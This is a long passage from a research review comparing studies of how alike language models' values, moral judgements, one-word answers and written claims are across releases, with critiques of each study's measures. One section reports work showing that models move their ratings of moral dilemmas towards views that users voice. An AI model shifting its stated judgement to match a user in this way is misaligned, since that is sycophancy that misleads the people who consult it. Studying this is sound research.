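Which foundation ranks highest also depends on the test. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compare people who had each done one good or bad thing. The researchers used these comparisons to rate the 229 acts with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Acts involving authority had the highest average in eight of the ten models, and acts involving sanctity had the lowest in all ten. These averages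 depend heavily on how good or bad the acts in each category happen to be, so they don't contradict the weak concern for authority that Kirgis found. Because all the models rated the same acts, similar foundation scores are also weak evidence of similar moral views.

Small models also vary their answers too little when asked to represent other cultures. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered a revised version of the questionnaire from different cultural perspectives. Its ratings for loyalty and authority barely changed from one culture to another, although these are the foundations on which people from different cultures disagree most. Mistral 7B's ratings varied more, but they were off in the same direction for every culture.

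### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

Huang, Qin and colleagues report the most striking agreement between models. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, about work, money, education, relationships and ethics, and turned each into five questions, each with four possible actions. Every action expressed one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, security, power or self-direction. Five models from American companies and five from Chinese companies answered the questions. The researchers calculated how often each model chose each value, then correlated these ten figures between models. The correlation was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, whereas it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

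Averaging value scores across dilemmas very probably inflates the agreement between models. Suppose one dilemma concerns a job offer abroad and another a sick parent. One model advises taking the job (self-direction) and moving home to look after the parent (benevolence). Another advises turning down the job to stay near friends (benevolence) and keeping to one's own plans despite the illness (self-direction). Each model chose each value once, so their average scores are identical, although they gave opposite advice in both cases.

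The same can happen on a large scale. If two models each chose at random among the four actions in every question, with probabilities of 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent, they would pick the same action only about a third of the time. Over 15,000 questions, however, their value scores would be almost identical. The actual models ran at a temperature of zero or close to it, so they were not choosing at random. Their agreement on individual questions may well be high, but a correlation between ten averages doesn't measure it.

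The correlation also does not measure how strong a preference is. If one model chooses three values 20, 10 and 0 per cent of the time and another chooses them 12, 10 and 8 per cent of the time, the correlation over those three values is 1, though the second model's choices are much more evenly spread.

Some of the apparent disagreement between people is noise, because each of the 47 participants in the analysis answered only about 110 questions. With so few answers, chance could easily shift the share of any one value by three percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points for a model that answered all 15,000 questions.

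Huang and colleagues found that the average of the participants correlated at 0.99 with the average of the models. So people who disagree widely can produce almost the same ten averages as the models, and a correlation of 0.99 between two models is poor evidence that they would make the same choices.

However, reducing the answers to ten scores does not guarantee perfect agreement. On a standard questionnaire about the same ten values, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with the other models averaged only 0.70, while the remaining pairs were above 0.85. The models' answers to the dilemmas probably do reflect shared priorities, or at least similar judgments about what kinds of advice are sensible. A better test would count how often two models choose the same action in the same dilemma and compare that with how often two people do.

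The models could also recognise values that they seldom chose. When told to pick the action that best expressed a given value, four of them were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average. They were slightly less accurate when answering as a person who held the value, and the largest drop was 6.6 points, for Gemini on achievement. By this test, the models could represent a much wider range of values when instructed to than they usually chose, although picking an action from a list is easier than arguing for it.

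### Agreement on single questions

Two studies come closer to comparing individual choices. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) summarises the survey whose consistency measure appeared earlier. The survey, run in May 2023, covered 28 models and roughly 1,400 situations. Half the situations were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. In these, most models chose each action about half the time. A few large commercial models strongly favoured one action in each, gave the same answer under different wordings and tended to agree with one another.

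Those few models had been trained extensively on human preferences, and Shi and Scherrer suggest that this training may have instilled the shared views. They also differed from the other models in size and developer, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The other models were not necessarily more pluralistic, since Shi and Scherrer interpret an even split in a model's answers that persists across wordings as the absence of a strong opinion.

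In a more recent study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had ten models compare single acts, and also people who had each done two things. When two people's acts added up to nearly the same score, all ten models ranked a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues. The researchers put five such comparisons to 25 people, who were divided, but the ten models all agreed on each one.

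If models differed as much as people who split 60 to 40, ten of them would all agree on any one comparison about 0.6 per cent of the time. But the five comparisons all test the same preference, so they are closer to one finding than five. The researchers also counted whichever person had the higher overall rating as the model's choice, so a model that preferred that person 55 per cent of the time would count the same as one that always did.

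Raw scores for the 160 two-act profiles are bound to correlate between models, because any sensible judge will rate a person with two great virtues above a person with two serious wrongs. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues also looked at how far each profile's score lay above or below what its two acts predicted. These departures correlated between models at 0.565 on average. That is well below 0.99, but it shows that models share some quirks of judgement as well as the obvious priorities. Noise in the ratings probably lowers the figure, since each profile appeared in only about 15 comparisons per model.

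### Convergence with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested directly whether preferences become more alike as models grow more capable. They made 18 open and five commercial models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. Each pair appeared in both orders. From the choices, they estimated how much each model valued each outcome, with the formula

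P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that value (how much it fluctuates), and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average of 1, the other outcome has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models, as measured by the multi-subject exam MMLU, had firmer preferences, so their choices between two outcomes varied less. Their values were also more similar to one another, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the cause is overlapping training text, but they did not test this.

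Part of the convergence could be an effect of measurement. Weaker models chose less consistently and more often had circular preferences, for example preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. This noise lowers the measured similarity between any two models. If two models had identical underlying preferences, but half the variance in each one's scores was noise, the scores would correlate at only 0.5. With 5 per cent noise, they would correlate at 0.95. Capable models could therefore appear to converge just because researchers can measure their preferences more accurately. Similarly, a weak model that always picks the first option seems undecided once its answers in both orders are combined, so preferences may seem to grow firmer partly because more capable models do this less.

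Many of the 500 outcomes also have an obvious ranking, and agreement on those is weak evidence of agreement on contested questions. On 150 US policy proposals, the models were tightly clustered compared with more than 30 politicians and party averages. But Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians, and Pew's experiments showed that models tend to exaggerate partisan differences. The real politicians might be closer together, which would make the models' clustering less exceptional.

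Models can move towards one another and away from people at the same time, so convergence between models is consistent with Kirgis's finding that more capable models are further from the average American. Neither study tracks releases over time. Both compare models by capability, and a more capable model may be a newer release or a larger one.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* compares the choices of current models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model has to say, for example, which of two people, companies or countries it would rather see gain influence. On the dashboard's front page, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) report "clear differences" in whom AIs favour. This might mean that the models disagree with one another, or that they all favour some people over others. Only the second reading is compatible with strong convergence.

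The dashboard is not designed to measure how much a single model's answers vary. Each model answers once for each order of a pair, and the ranking excludes refusals. A model that chose at random would still pick the same winner in both orders half the time, which would look like a firm preference. But the Center publishes the outcome of every pair, so other researchers could count how often two models choose differently and repeat the count as new models are released.

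*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compares older models with newer ones. It had models rate moral dilemmas on a scale, then showed them a view that differed from their own and measured how far their answers moved towards it. Models moved readily towards nearby views and much less towards views beyond a certain distance. That distance tended to be greater for the newer models, so their answers could be shifted across a wider part of the scale.

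Before any such prompting, some of the newer models gave extreme answers. The most common rating was at one end of the scale in 63 per cent of dilemmas for GPT-5.4 and 62 per cent for Qwen 3.7 Max. An extreme rating does not show how often the model would repeat it. A model that readily adopts a user's opinion also might not offer that opinion to someone who had not voiced it.

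## Choices with no right answer

Researchers have given long series of model releases identical requests to name a tree, pick a number or choose the most important sentences in an article. Few studies of opinion have done this. The answers reveal nothing about a model's morals or politics, but if models settle on fewer answers with each release whatever the subject, their opinions may follow the same pattern.

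Greater accuracy can't explain convergence on these requests, because "oak" is no more accurate an answer than "beech". When a question does have a right answer, models can become more alike just by making fewer mistakes. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) gives an example in which models from different companies calculated a ratio from transcripts. Agreement between the companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 when the researchers switched to newer versions, but each model also moved closer to a conventional calculation, partly because the newer versions were better at counting the length of a transcript.

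### The one-word census

Parikh's census covers 105 models and 96 prompts. One prompt asks for any word, and the other 95 ask for an example of a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received every prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation. Most categories are everyday ones, such as cheeses, rivers and dog breeds. A few, such as "a virtue" and "a religion", are closer to values, but answering "honesty" when asked for a virtue isn't taking a side on any issue.

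The main score is the surprisal introduced earlier, which Parikh calls answer-choice surprisal. In full, the formula is

s = −log₂ [(c + 1) / (n + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, n is the total number of answers they gave to the prompt, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 to c keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

Suppose the other models gave 800 answers to "Name a cheese", of which 640 were "cheddar", 100 were "gouda" and the other 60 were split among eight more cheeses. "Cheddar" then scores 0.34 bits, "gouda" scores 3.0, and a cheese that no other model named scores 9.7. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. A model that gives "gouda" all eight times gets 3.0 for this prompt, while one that gives "cheddar" four times and "gouda" four times gets 1.7, although its answers are more varied.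 Parikh therefore also reports the number of different answers a model gives per attempt, to measure within-model spread.

Scores ranged from 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. Phi-4 gave about five different answers in eight attempts, and 32 per cent of its answers were ones that no other model gave. A typical answer from Opus 4.5 made up 50 per cent of the other models' answers.

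### From one release to the next

Across six lineages, later releases tended to have lower surprisal, with a correlation of −0.27. If release order made no difference, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time (p = 0.042). The correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42) when Parikh separated the tiers. There could still be a trend, because separating the tiers leaves series of only two to seven releases, in which a modest decline would be hard to detect. Even the first correlation is weak, since release order would account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores.

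The Qwen models show why newer models should be compared with older ones in the same tier. Between the two versions with 27 billion parameters, the score rose from 1.28 bits for Qwen 3.5 to 1.57 for Qwen 3.8. There appears to be a clear move towards conventional answers when the models differ in size, with the score falling from 1.98 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to 1.20 for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8.

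The table shows some of the census series that stay within one tier or product line. The last column converts Parikh's figures into the average number of different answers in eight attempts.

| Releases, in order | Surprisal (bits) | Different answers in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 1.32, 1.00, 1.14, 1.12, 1.21, 1.67, 1.35 | 1.4, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.4 |
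| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5, 5.5 | 1.35, 1.44, 1.19, 1.98 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.94, 1.37, 1.24 | 1.8, 1.8, 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 1.60, 1.60 | 2.0, 2.1 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5, 3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8 | 1.63, 1.98, 1.24, 1.13, 1.20 | 1.9, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 |
| Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 1.82, 1.44, 1.17, 1.19, 1.20 | 1.8, 1.9, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 |

Most of these scores could be off by 0.15 to 0.3 bits, so the differences between the last three Grok models are too small to distinguish from error. The fall from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.5 is much larger.

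Four lineages narrowed overall, but Claude's fifth generation moved the other way. The census's eight fourth-generation Claude models average 1.27 bits, and its six fifth-generation models average 1.54. The reversal was uneven. Sonnet 5 was among the most conventional models in the census, but its successor, Sonnet 5.5, was more unusual than GPT-4 Turbo. Fable, a tier Anthropic introduced with the fifth generation, fell from 1.76 bits in version 5 to 1.30 in version 5.1.

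A change seen in a single release may not last. Parikh's first round, in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol had just come out, and it scored well above GPT-5, 5.4 and 5.5. Parikh suggested that OpenAI might be letting its most expensive models give less conventional answers, but the scores of the next two Sol releases returned to the old level.

DeepSeek's models don't fit a steady trend either. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 1.61 bits, V3.2 scored 3.23, and the two V4 models scored 1.81 and 1.89. V3.2 was developed through further training of the same pretrained model as V3, so a different initial training run cannot explain its higher score.

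The last column of the table matters more for within-model spread, and it hardly changes. Sonnet 5.5 had much higher surprisal than Sonnet 5 but gave only slightly more varied answers, while Sol's answers became far more conventional but barely less varied. In both cases, the change was mostly in which answers the model favoured. So in these series the census mostly shows models moving towards or away from one another, with each about as repetitive as before. The spread also had little room to fall, because a model that always repeats itself still gives one distinct answer out of eight.

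The pool of answers comes mostly from recent models, which could make an older model look unusual merely because it is outnumbered. Parikh checked this in the first round by scoring every model against a pool with equal numbers of older, intermediate and recent models. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.992 with the original. The census also collected all its answers in 2026 through a commercial service, so it lacks older models that the service no longer offered, and the older models it includes may not be typical of their time.

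### Shared favourites and rarer answers

In the first round, "oak" made up 94 per cent of the trees the models named, and "hammer" made up 94 per cent of the tools. When they could choose any English word, the models picked "serendipity" 41 per cent of the time. Even when they did not give the most common answer, they often agreed on the alternative. For example, "mustard" made up 95 per cent of the condiments they named other than ketchup.

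Asking for something different widened the range of answers only a little. When Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit", the 44 models named 12 fruits instead of four, but "durian" and "rambutan" together made up 78 per cent of the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked to pick a random number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78 per cent of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent. In both cases, the models could give a wider range of answers than their defaults suggested, but they mostly replaced one favourite with another.

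Models that share favourite answers can still be told apart. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tried to identify 94 of the census models from their answers alone. He compared each set of new answers with a record of how often every model had given each word, then chose the model most likely to have produced them. With one answer to each of 40 questions, he found the right model 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. A simpler method, which only counted matches with each model's favourite answers, was right 76 per cent of the time in a closely similar test. The occasional answers therefore help distinguish models that share many favourites, because a model that gives an unusual answer, such as "petrichor" where the others give "lavender", tends to give it again.

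*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found the same combination of narrow and distinctive answers in a larger group of 165 models, which were asked to pick random numbers, colours, animals and the like in four languages. The median entropy was 1.0 bit, equivalent to two equally common answers. Yet two halves of one model's answers were about ten times closer to each other than those of two different models.

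Post-training can make each model's answers more predictable without making different models agree. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probabilities that open models gave to each number in a range. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained one spread its probabilities less evenly. In the range from 1 to 10, 7 was the usual favourite, but in the other ranges no number was the favourite in more than 42 per cent of the post-trained set-ups.

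### Compared with people's first answers

A high level of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much people would agree. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which examines a widely cited claim that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". They point out that the original researchers compared replies to the same prompt with replies to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Counting identical words, as Parikh does, avoids vague judgements of resemblance, but some agreement is still to be expected because certain trees and tools come to mind more readily than others.

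For 20 of his categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with those American undergraduates gave around 2004. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. In the first round, the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The most common answer made up 66 per cent of the models' answers on average, compared with 36 per cent of the students'. "Oak" was the first tree that came to mind for 31 per cent of students.

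The comparison is not exact. The students had to list as many members of each category as they could, and only the first item on each list counts, while a model had to give just one word. The students were also similar in age and education, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would make the gap larger. On the other hand, some of the students' variety came from mistakes or loose definitions. The tomato may be an example, since 11 per cent of the students but none of the models named it as a vegetable.

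Countries were the clearest exception. Sixty-six per cent of the students named the United States, while the models mostly named Canada, Japan or France. The models' answers were more varied here because the students shared a nationality. A comparison group of people from several countries would probably have reversed the result.

The gap between 2.2 and 8.9 also compares all the models with one group of people, so it does not show whether the newest models are further from people than the oldest.

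### Which sentences matter

Another group of researchers compared the sentences that 18 models and human readers picked out as important in 120 web documents. The readers had made 2,523 sets of highlights for their own purposes, on a platform that hides other people's highlights by default. The models ranked the sentences in the same documents by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth, which was 14 of the 70 sentences in the median document. Two readers had 4.1 sentences in common, and two models had 8.7.

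These raw figures can mislead, because two parties may agree only in preferring long sentences near the beginning. The researchers therefore replaced each party's sentences at random with others of similar length from a similar part of the document, and counted how many the two sets still shared. Their measure is

agreement = (shared sentences − shared sentences after replacement) / sentences chosen

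Suppose two models choose 14 sentences each and share six, while the random replacements share 4.6 on average. Their agreement is (6 − 4.6)/14, or +0.10. A method that picks the opening sentences of every document scores about zero in every comparison.

On this measure, agreement between two human readers was +0.040. The median for all 153 pairs of models was +0.093. It was +0.056 for pairs of models from 2024, not far above the agreement between readers, and +0.178 for pairs from 2026.

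Newer models also agreed more with the readers, at +0.037 compared with +0.013 for the 2024 models. Some of the convergence could therefore come from models getting better at identifying what people find important, but not all of it. The combined choices of six readers predicted another reader's choices at about +0.056, which is a reasonable estimate of the most any model could agree with a reader. The 2026 models agreed with one another more than three times as much.

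Two differences between the readers and the models inflate the gap. The models supplied their top choices, but when a reader had highlighted too many sentences, the researchers had to keep a random selection. When they also selected randomly from the choices of two leading models, the models' agreement fell from +0.203 to +0.122, still about three times the human figure. The second difference is that only the models were following an instruction. A model kept 91 per cent of its normal agreement with itself when the instruction was reworded, but only 39 per cent when the goal changed from judging importance to predicting what a reader would highlight. People might well have agreed more if they had all received the same instruction.

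The evidence that agreement increased from 2024 to 2026 is weaker than the evidence for the gap between models and people. Four of the five 2024 models were open and none was among the most capable of its day, while five of the six 2026 models were commercial and three were frontier models. The newer models were therefore also larger and more capable, which may explain some of the increase. The smallest models in the study agreed about as much as readers do, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models gave more similar answers in all 14 subjects of a difficult exam. Agreement also increased among open models alone, from +0.046 in 2024 to +0.094 in 2025, and among frontier models alone, from +0.104 in 2025 to +0.222 in 2026, but each of these figures comes from at most ten pairs of models.

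The researchers then recorded their predictions and tested their conclusions on GPT-5.5 and the three tiers of GPT-5.6, none of which were in the main analysis. As predicted, these models agreed strongly with three leading models from the original group, with a median of +0.224, and none agreed with readers clearly more than readers agree with one another. The researchers had also expected agreement to keep rising along a series of OpenAI releases of the same tier, but agreement with the leading model they used for comparison moved between +0.187 and +0.234 in no particular order. The series covers only a few months, so it can't refute a trend over two years. However, it separates recency from size better than any other part of the study, and recency alone made no visible difference there.

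### How far this applies to opinions

Models that give repetitive answers about cheeses also seem to give repetitive answers about opinions. Some of the models in the census also appear in Wightman and colleagues' study of the European Social Survey, where Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 varied their answers less than GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 varied its answers less than DeepSeek V4. The census gives the same order, with about 1.2 different answers in eight for the two Claude models, 1.8 for GPT-5.5 and 2.4 or more for the DeepSeek V4 models. The comparison covers only a handful of models from three developers, but it suggests that a model's tendency to repeat itself is fairly general.

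Training results point the same way. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers from one family of open models on 15 tasks. The reasoning version lost variety on both neutral and value-laden tasks, including a 78 per cent loss on a set of prompts about contested values. *Emulate or Estimate?* suggests this may happen because a post-trained model answers everything as a single character, the assistant, even when it is playing someone else. That character would have habits in politics as well as in matters of taste. The paper does not settle whether this explanation is right or whether post-training makes all output more predictable.

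A change in a model's one-word answers is poor evidence that its opinions have changed. Developers measure political bias and train models to reduce it, as OpenAI says it did for GPT-5, but they have no comparable reason to care which tree a model names when asked for one. A new model could therefore give more uniform answers about abortion while its one-word answers stayed the same. Sonnet 5.5's move to unusual one-word answers is also poor evidence that it expresses unusual political views.

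Unlike a request to name a tree, political questions also allow a neutral answer. In the political tests, much of the possible narrowing came from models that hedged or declined more often, which a prompt that asks for one word cannot detect. A one-word answer also cannot set out several views, as a long reply about the death penalty can. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares studies of post-training and finds that they use "diversity" for different things, from varied wording to the number of perspectives within one response.

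Agreement between models also depends on the subject. Pothugunta and Lalor found that models agreed with one another more than people did about corruption and science, but less about ethical values. An average over trees, rivers and condiments does not show these differences.

The sentence-marking results may apply more directly to political information than to political opinion. If several assistants pick out the same sentences when they summarise a news article, people who use different assistants will see the same points and miss the same ones, even if no assistant expresses a view. However, the study's 120 documents were general web pages, and its models ranked sentences instead of writing summaries.

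## Claims and wording in written answers

People who ask a chatbot about nuclear weapons or same-sex marriage usually get several paragraphs, not a single word or a choice from a list. Studies that compare successive models on written answers seem to contradict one another, largely because they counted different things and differed in whether they compared a model with itself or with other models. None counted opinions directly. In one study, newer models make a wider range of claims. In another, rival companies' models give increasingly similar creative answers. In a third, models repeat themselves more but have become easier to tell apart.

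### Seventy million claims

Wright and colleagues had 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families write about 155 topics. Thirty were general topics, including nuclear weapons, same-sex marriage and affirmative action, and the other 125 were people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered the same 200 requests for every topic, such as "write me an essay about [topic]", once with extracts from web pages and once without. This produced about 1.7 million responses.

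A Llama model then split the responses into short claims, three sentences at a time, which produced 70 million claims. A second program grouped claims as having the same meaning if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall came down in 1989" belong together, but "The Berlin Wall fell" does not, because it doesn't imply the year. To save computing time, the program compared each claim with only the six most similar ones. The researchers then trimmed the samples to equal coverage and calculated the effective number of claims (Hill-Shannon diversity) for each model and topic.

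An automated check, tested against human judgements, found that about 14 per cent of the ungrouped claims it examined belonged in an existing group. These missed matches make every model look more varied than it is. They would distort a comparison between releases only if newer models paraphrase themselves more than older ones do.

Diversity rose in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o, so most of the rise among OpenAI's models came with GPT-5. Google search results, up to 40 per topic, contained 3,110 effective claims per topic, at least 18.7 per cent more than GPT-5 produced. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

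Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues estimate about 910 effective claims for a medium-sized model, 219 more for a small one (up to 8 billion parameters) and 186 fewer for a large one (27 billion or more). The researchers suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements. The difference could also arise because small models make more mistakes, since the method counts false claims as well as true ones. A model that gave a politician a different birthplace in every essay would score higher than one that always gave the correct birthplace.

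Access to web pages added about 650 effective claims to an average of 940. The increase was greatest where the search results were varied, as they were for American topics. Comparing an older model that answers from memory with a newer one that searches the web would therefore show a large rise in diversity even if the models were otherwise identical.

For five of the eight countries where the researchers made this comparison, the models' claims also covered English Wikipedia articles on local topics more broadly than they covered the local-language ones. The reverse was not true for any country. All the requests were in English, which probably contributed to this difference.

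A model can make more claims without expressing more viewpoints, for example by adding the dates of five arms-control treaties to its essays on nuclear weapons. Its score might rise even if it also dropped the case for disarmament. Wright and colleagues report no separate trend over time for the contested issues among their topics, so their main result is evidence that models convey a wider range of information, but not a wider range of moral or political opinion.

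### What text embeddings miss

Most other studies of written answers use text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two lists a and b are is

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance.

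The measure is fast and needs no list of possible answers, but it suits opinions poorly because it is not very sensitive to contradiction. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" lowered the similarity more, to 0.805. Two essays that argue for and against the death penalty could therefore get a high score because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

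When the researchers reanalysed their 1.7 million responses with embeddings, most of the upward trend in diversity disappeared. Apart from Gemma 1 and GPT-5, the models differed little, and neither size nor access to web pages had a visible effect. Both analyses used the same texts, so whether diversity appears to rise clearly or hardly at all can depend on the choice of measure alone.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

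The best-known claim that models' answers have become uniform is based on embeddings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and gave each one to more than 70 models, 50 times per model, describing 25 of the models in detail. In 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. In one case, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

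Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed responses shared by the original team to find out how much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests.

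Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Answers to the same request are therefore more alike than they would be if they all expressed different ideas, but a similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that a given pair shares an idea.

The two teams also disagree about the most famous example, the request for a metaphor about time. In the version of the paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read the original team's answers and list what each one compared time to. The answers were highly concentrated around one idea instead of two, with 90 per cent mentioning a river and only 3 per cent mentioning weaving.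 Many rarer comparisons made up the rest.

Of the new answers from 15 mostly more recent models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 when the researchers kept only answers that settled on one metaphor, because most of the rarer ones came from five models that tended to offer several per answer. The chat model in Lake and colleagues' study also put several views into one reply.

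Nobody knows whether people would be more original. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and many people might also think of it first. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from paid online workers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Some of this dispute is about wording. In another version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the two clusters "visually prominent regions" of a simplified plot and warn that randomly paired answers are "not a matched baseline". That version also presents changes to training as one part of the remedy, whereas the version that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise concludes that training-level solutions are needed.

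Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request had some effect. In one version they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they told it to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, averaged over 12 topics. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that increase could easily be due to chance. As with requests for "an unusual fruit", rewording made the favourite answer less common but did not clearly give users a much wider choice.

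The dispute allows only a rough comparison between releases, because the requests were different and a few of the models were old. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805 in the newer group, close to what Jiang and colleagues had found, so there is no sign that models had become less repetitive.

### Creative answers from rival companies

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to compare 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* once and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test of creativity that asks for unusual uses of ordinary objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. They divided the releases into nine periods and measured the distance between models from different companies within each period.

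On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly among releases from 2025 onwards. To stop companies with many models from dominating the result, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The trend was downward every time on both sets of requests. Resampling does not remove the effect of new companies entering the market, because some companies appear only in the later periods.

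The fall also doesn't necessarily mean that the companies' models have moved towards one another. If all embeddings are scaled to the same length of 1, the expected distance between an answer from model A and one from model B is

distance = ½ (spread of A + spread of B) + ½ |mean of A − mean of B|²

A model's spread is the average distance between two of its own answers to the same request, and its mean is the average embedding of those answers. Suppose two models each have a spread of 0.30 and the last term, which measures the gap between their means, is 0.20. The average distance between their answers is then 0.50. If both models become more repetitive and their spreads fall to 0.20, that distance falls to 0.40, even though their means are as far apart as before. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per model for each request, so their data cannot separate a fall in spread within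 models from a fall in the differences between models.

Someone who asks several chatbots one question each gets more similar answers whatever the cause. But the cause would affect the results if that person asked each chatbot several times. In the example, the repeated answers would still show that the two models have different tendencies.

### Twenty-five ways to compare two answers

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected repeated answers, so they could measure both kinds of spread. They used 25 measures of similarity, covering content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. (Their lead author is not the Qiu of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.)

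First they checked some of these measures against human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings for each pair. Similarity between embeddings of the whole answers correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, but its correlation with the ratings of form was too weak to distinguish from zero. Comparing the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding program raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. In one pair, the embedding similarity was 0.85, but the raters scored overall similarity at only 2 out of 5 because the answers differed in content, length and layout.

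To study change over time, the researchers chose one open model per year for 2024, 2025 and 2026 from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). They gave each model 279 open-ended requests and kept at least 30 answers to each request. Answers from the same model became more alike on most measures. Of the 25 measures of distance between them, 22 changed by more than chance would explain, and 17 of those fell. Among the measures of distance between different models, 21 changed and 14 of those rose, so the models' answers mostly became less like one another's.

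The table shows how some of the distances between models changed from 2024 to 2026. A positive figure means the models became less alike.

| Measure | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Content matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared sequences of words (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length of answer | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
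| Opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

Most of the large increases concern style. Two chatbots that give the same arguments about affirmative action but end with different stock phrases are easier to tell apart, but they do not offer the reader a wider range of views. The sentence-by-sentence comparison comes closest to measuring the range of views, and it showed an increase of 9.6 per cent. Part of that increase may come from the growing differences in length, because a long answer contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one. The comparison also relies on embeddings, so it probably has some of the same trouble with contradictions.

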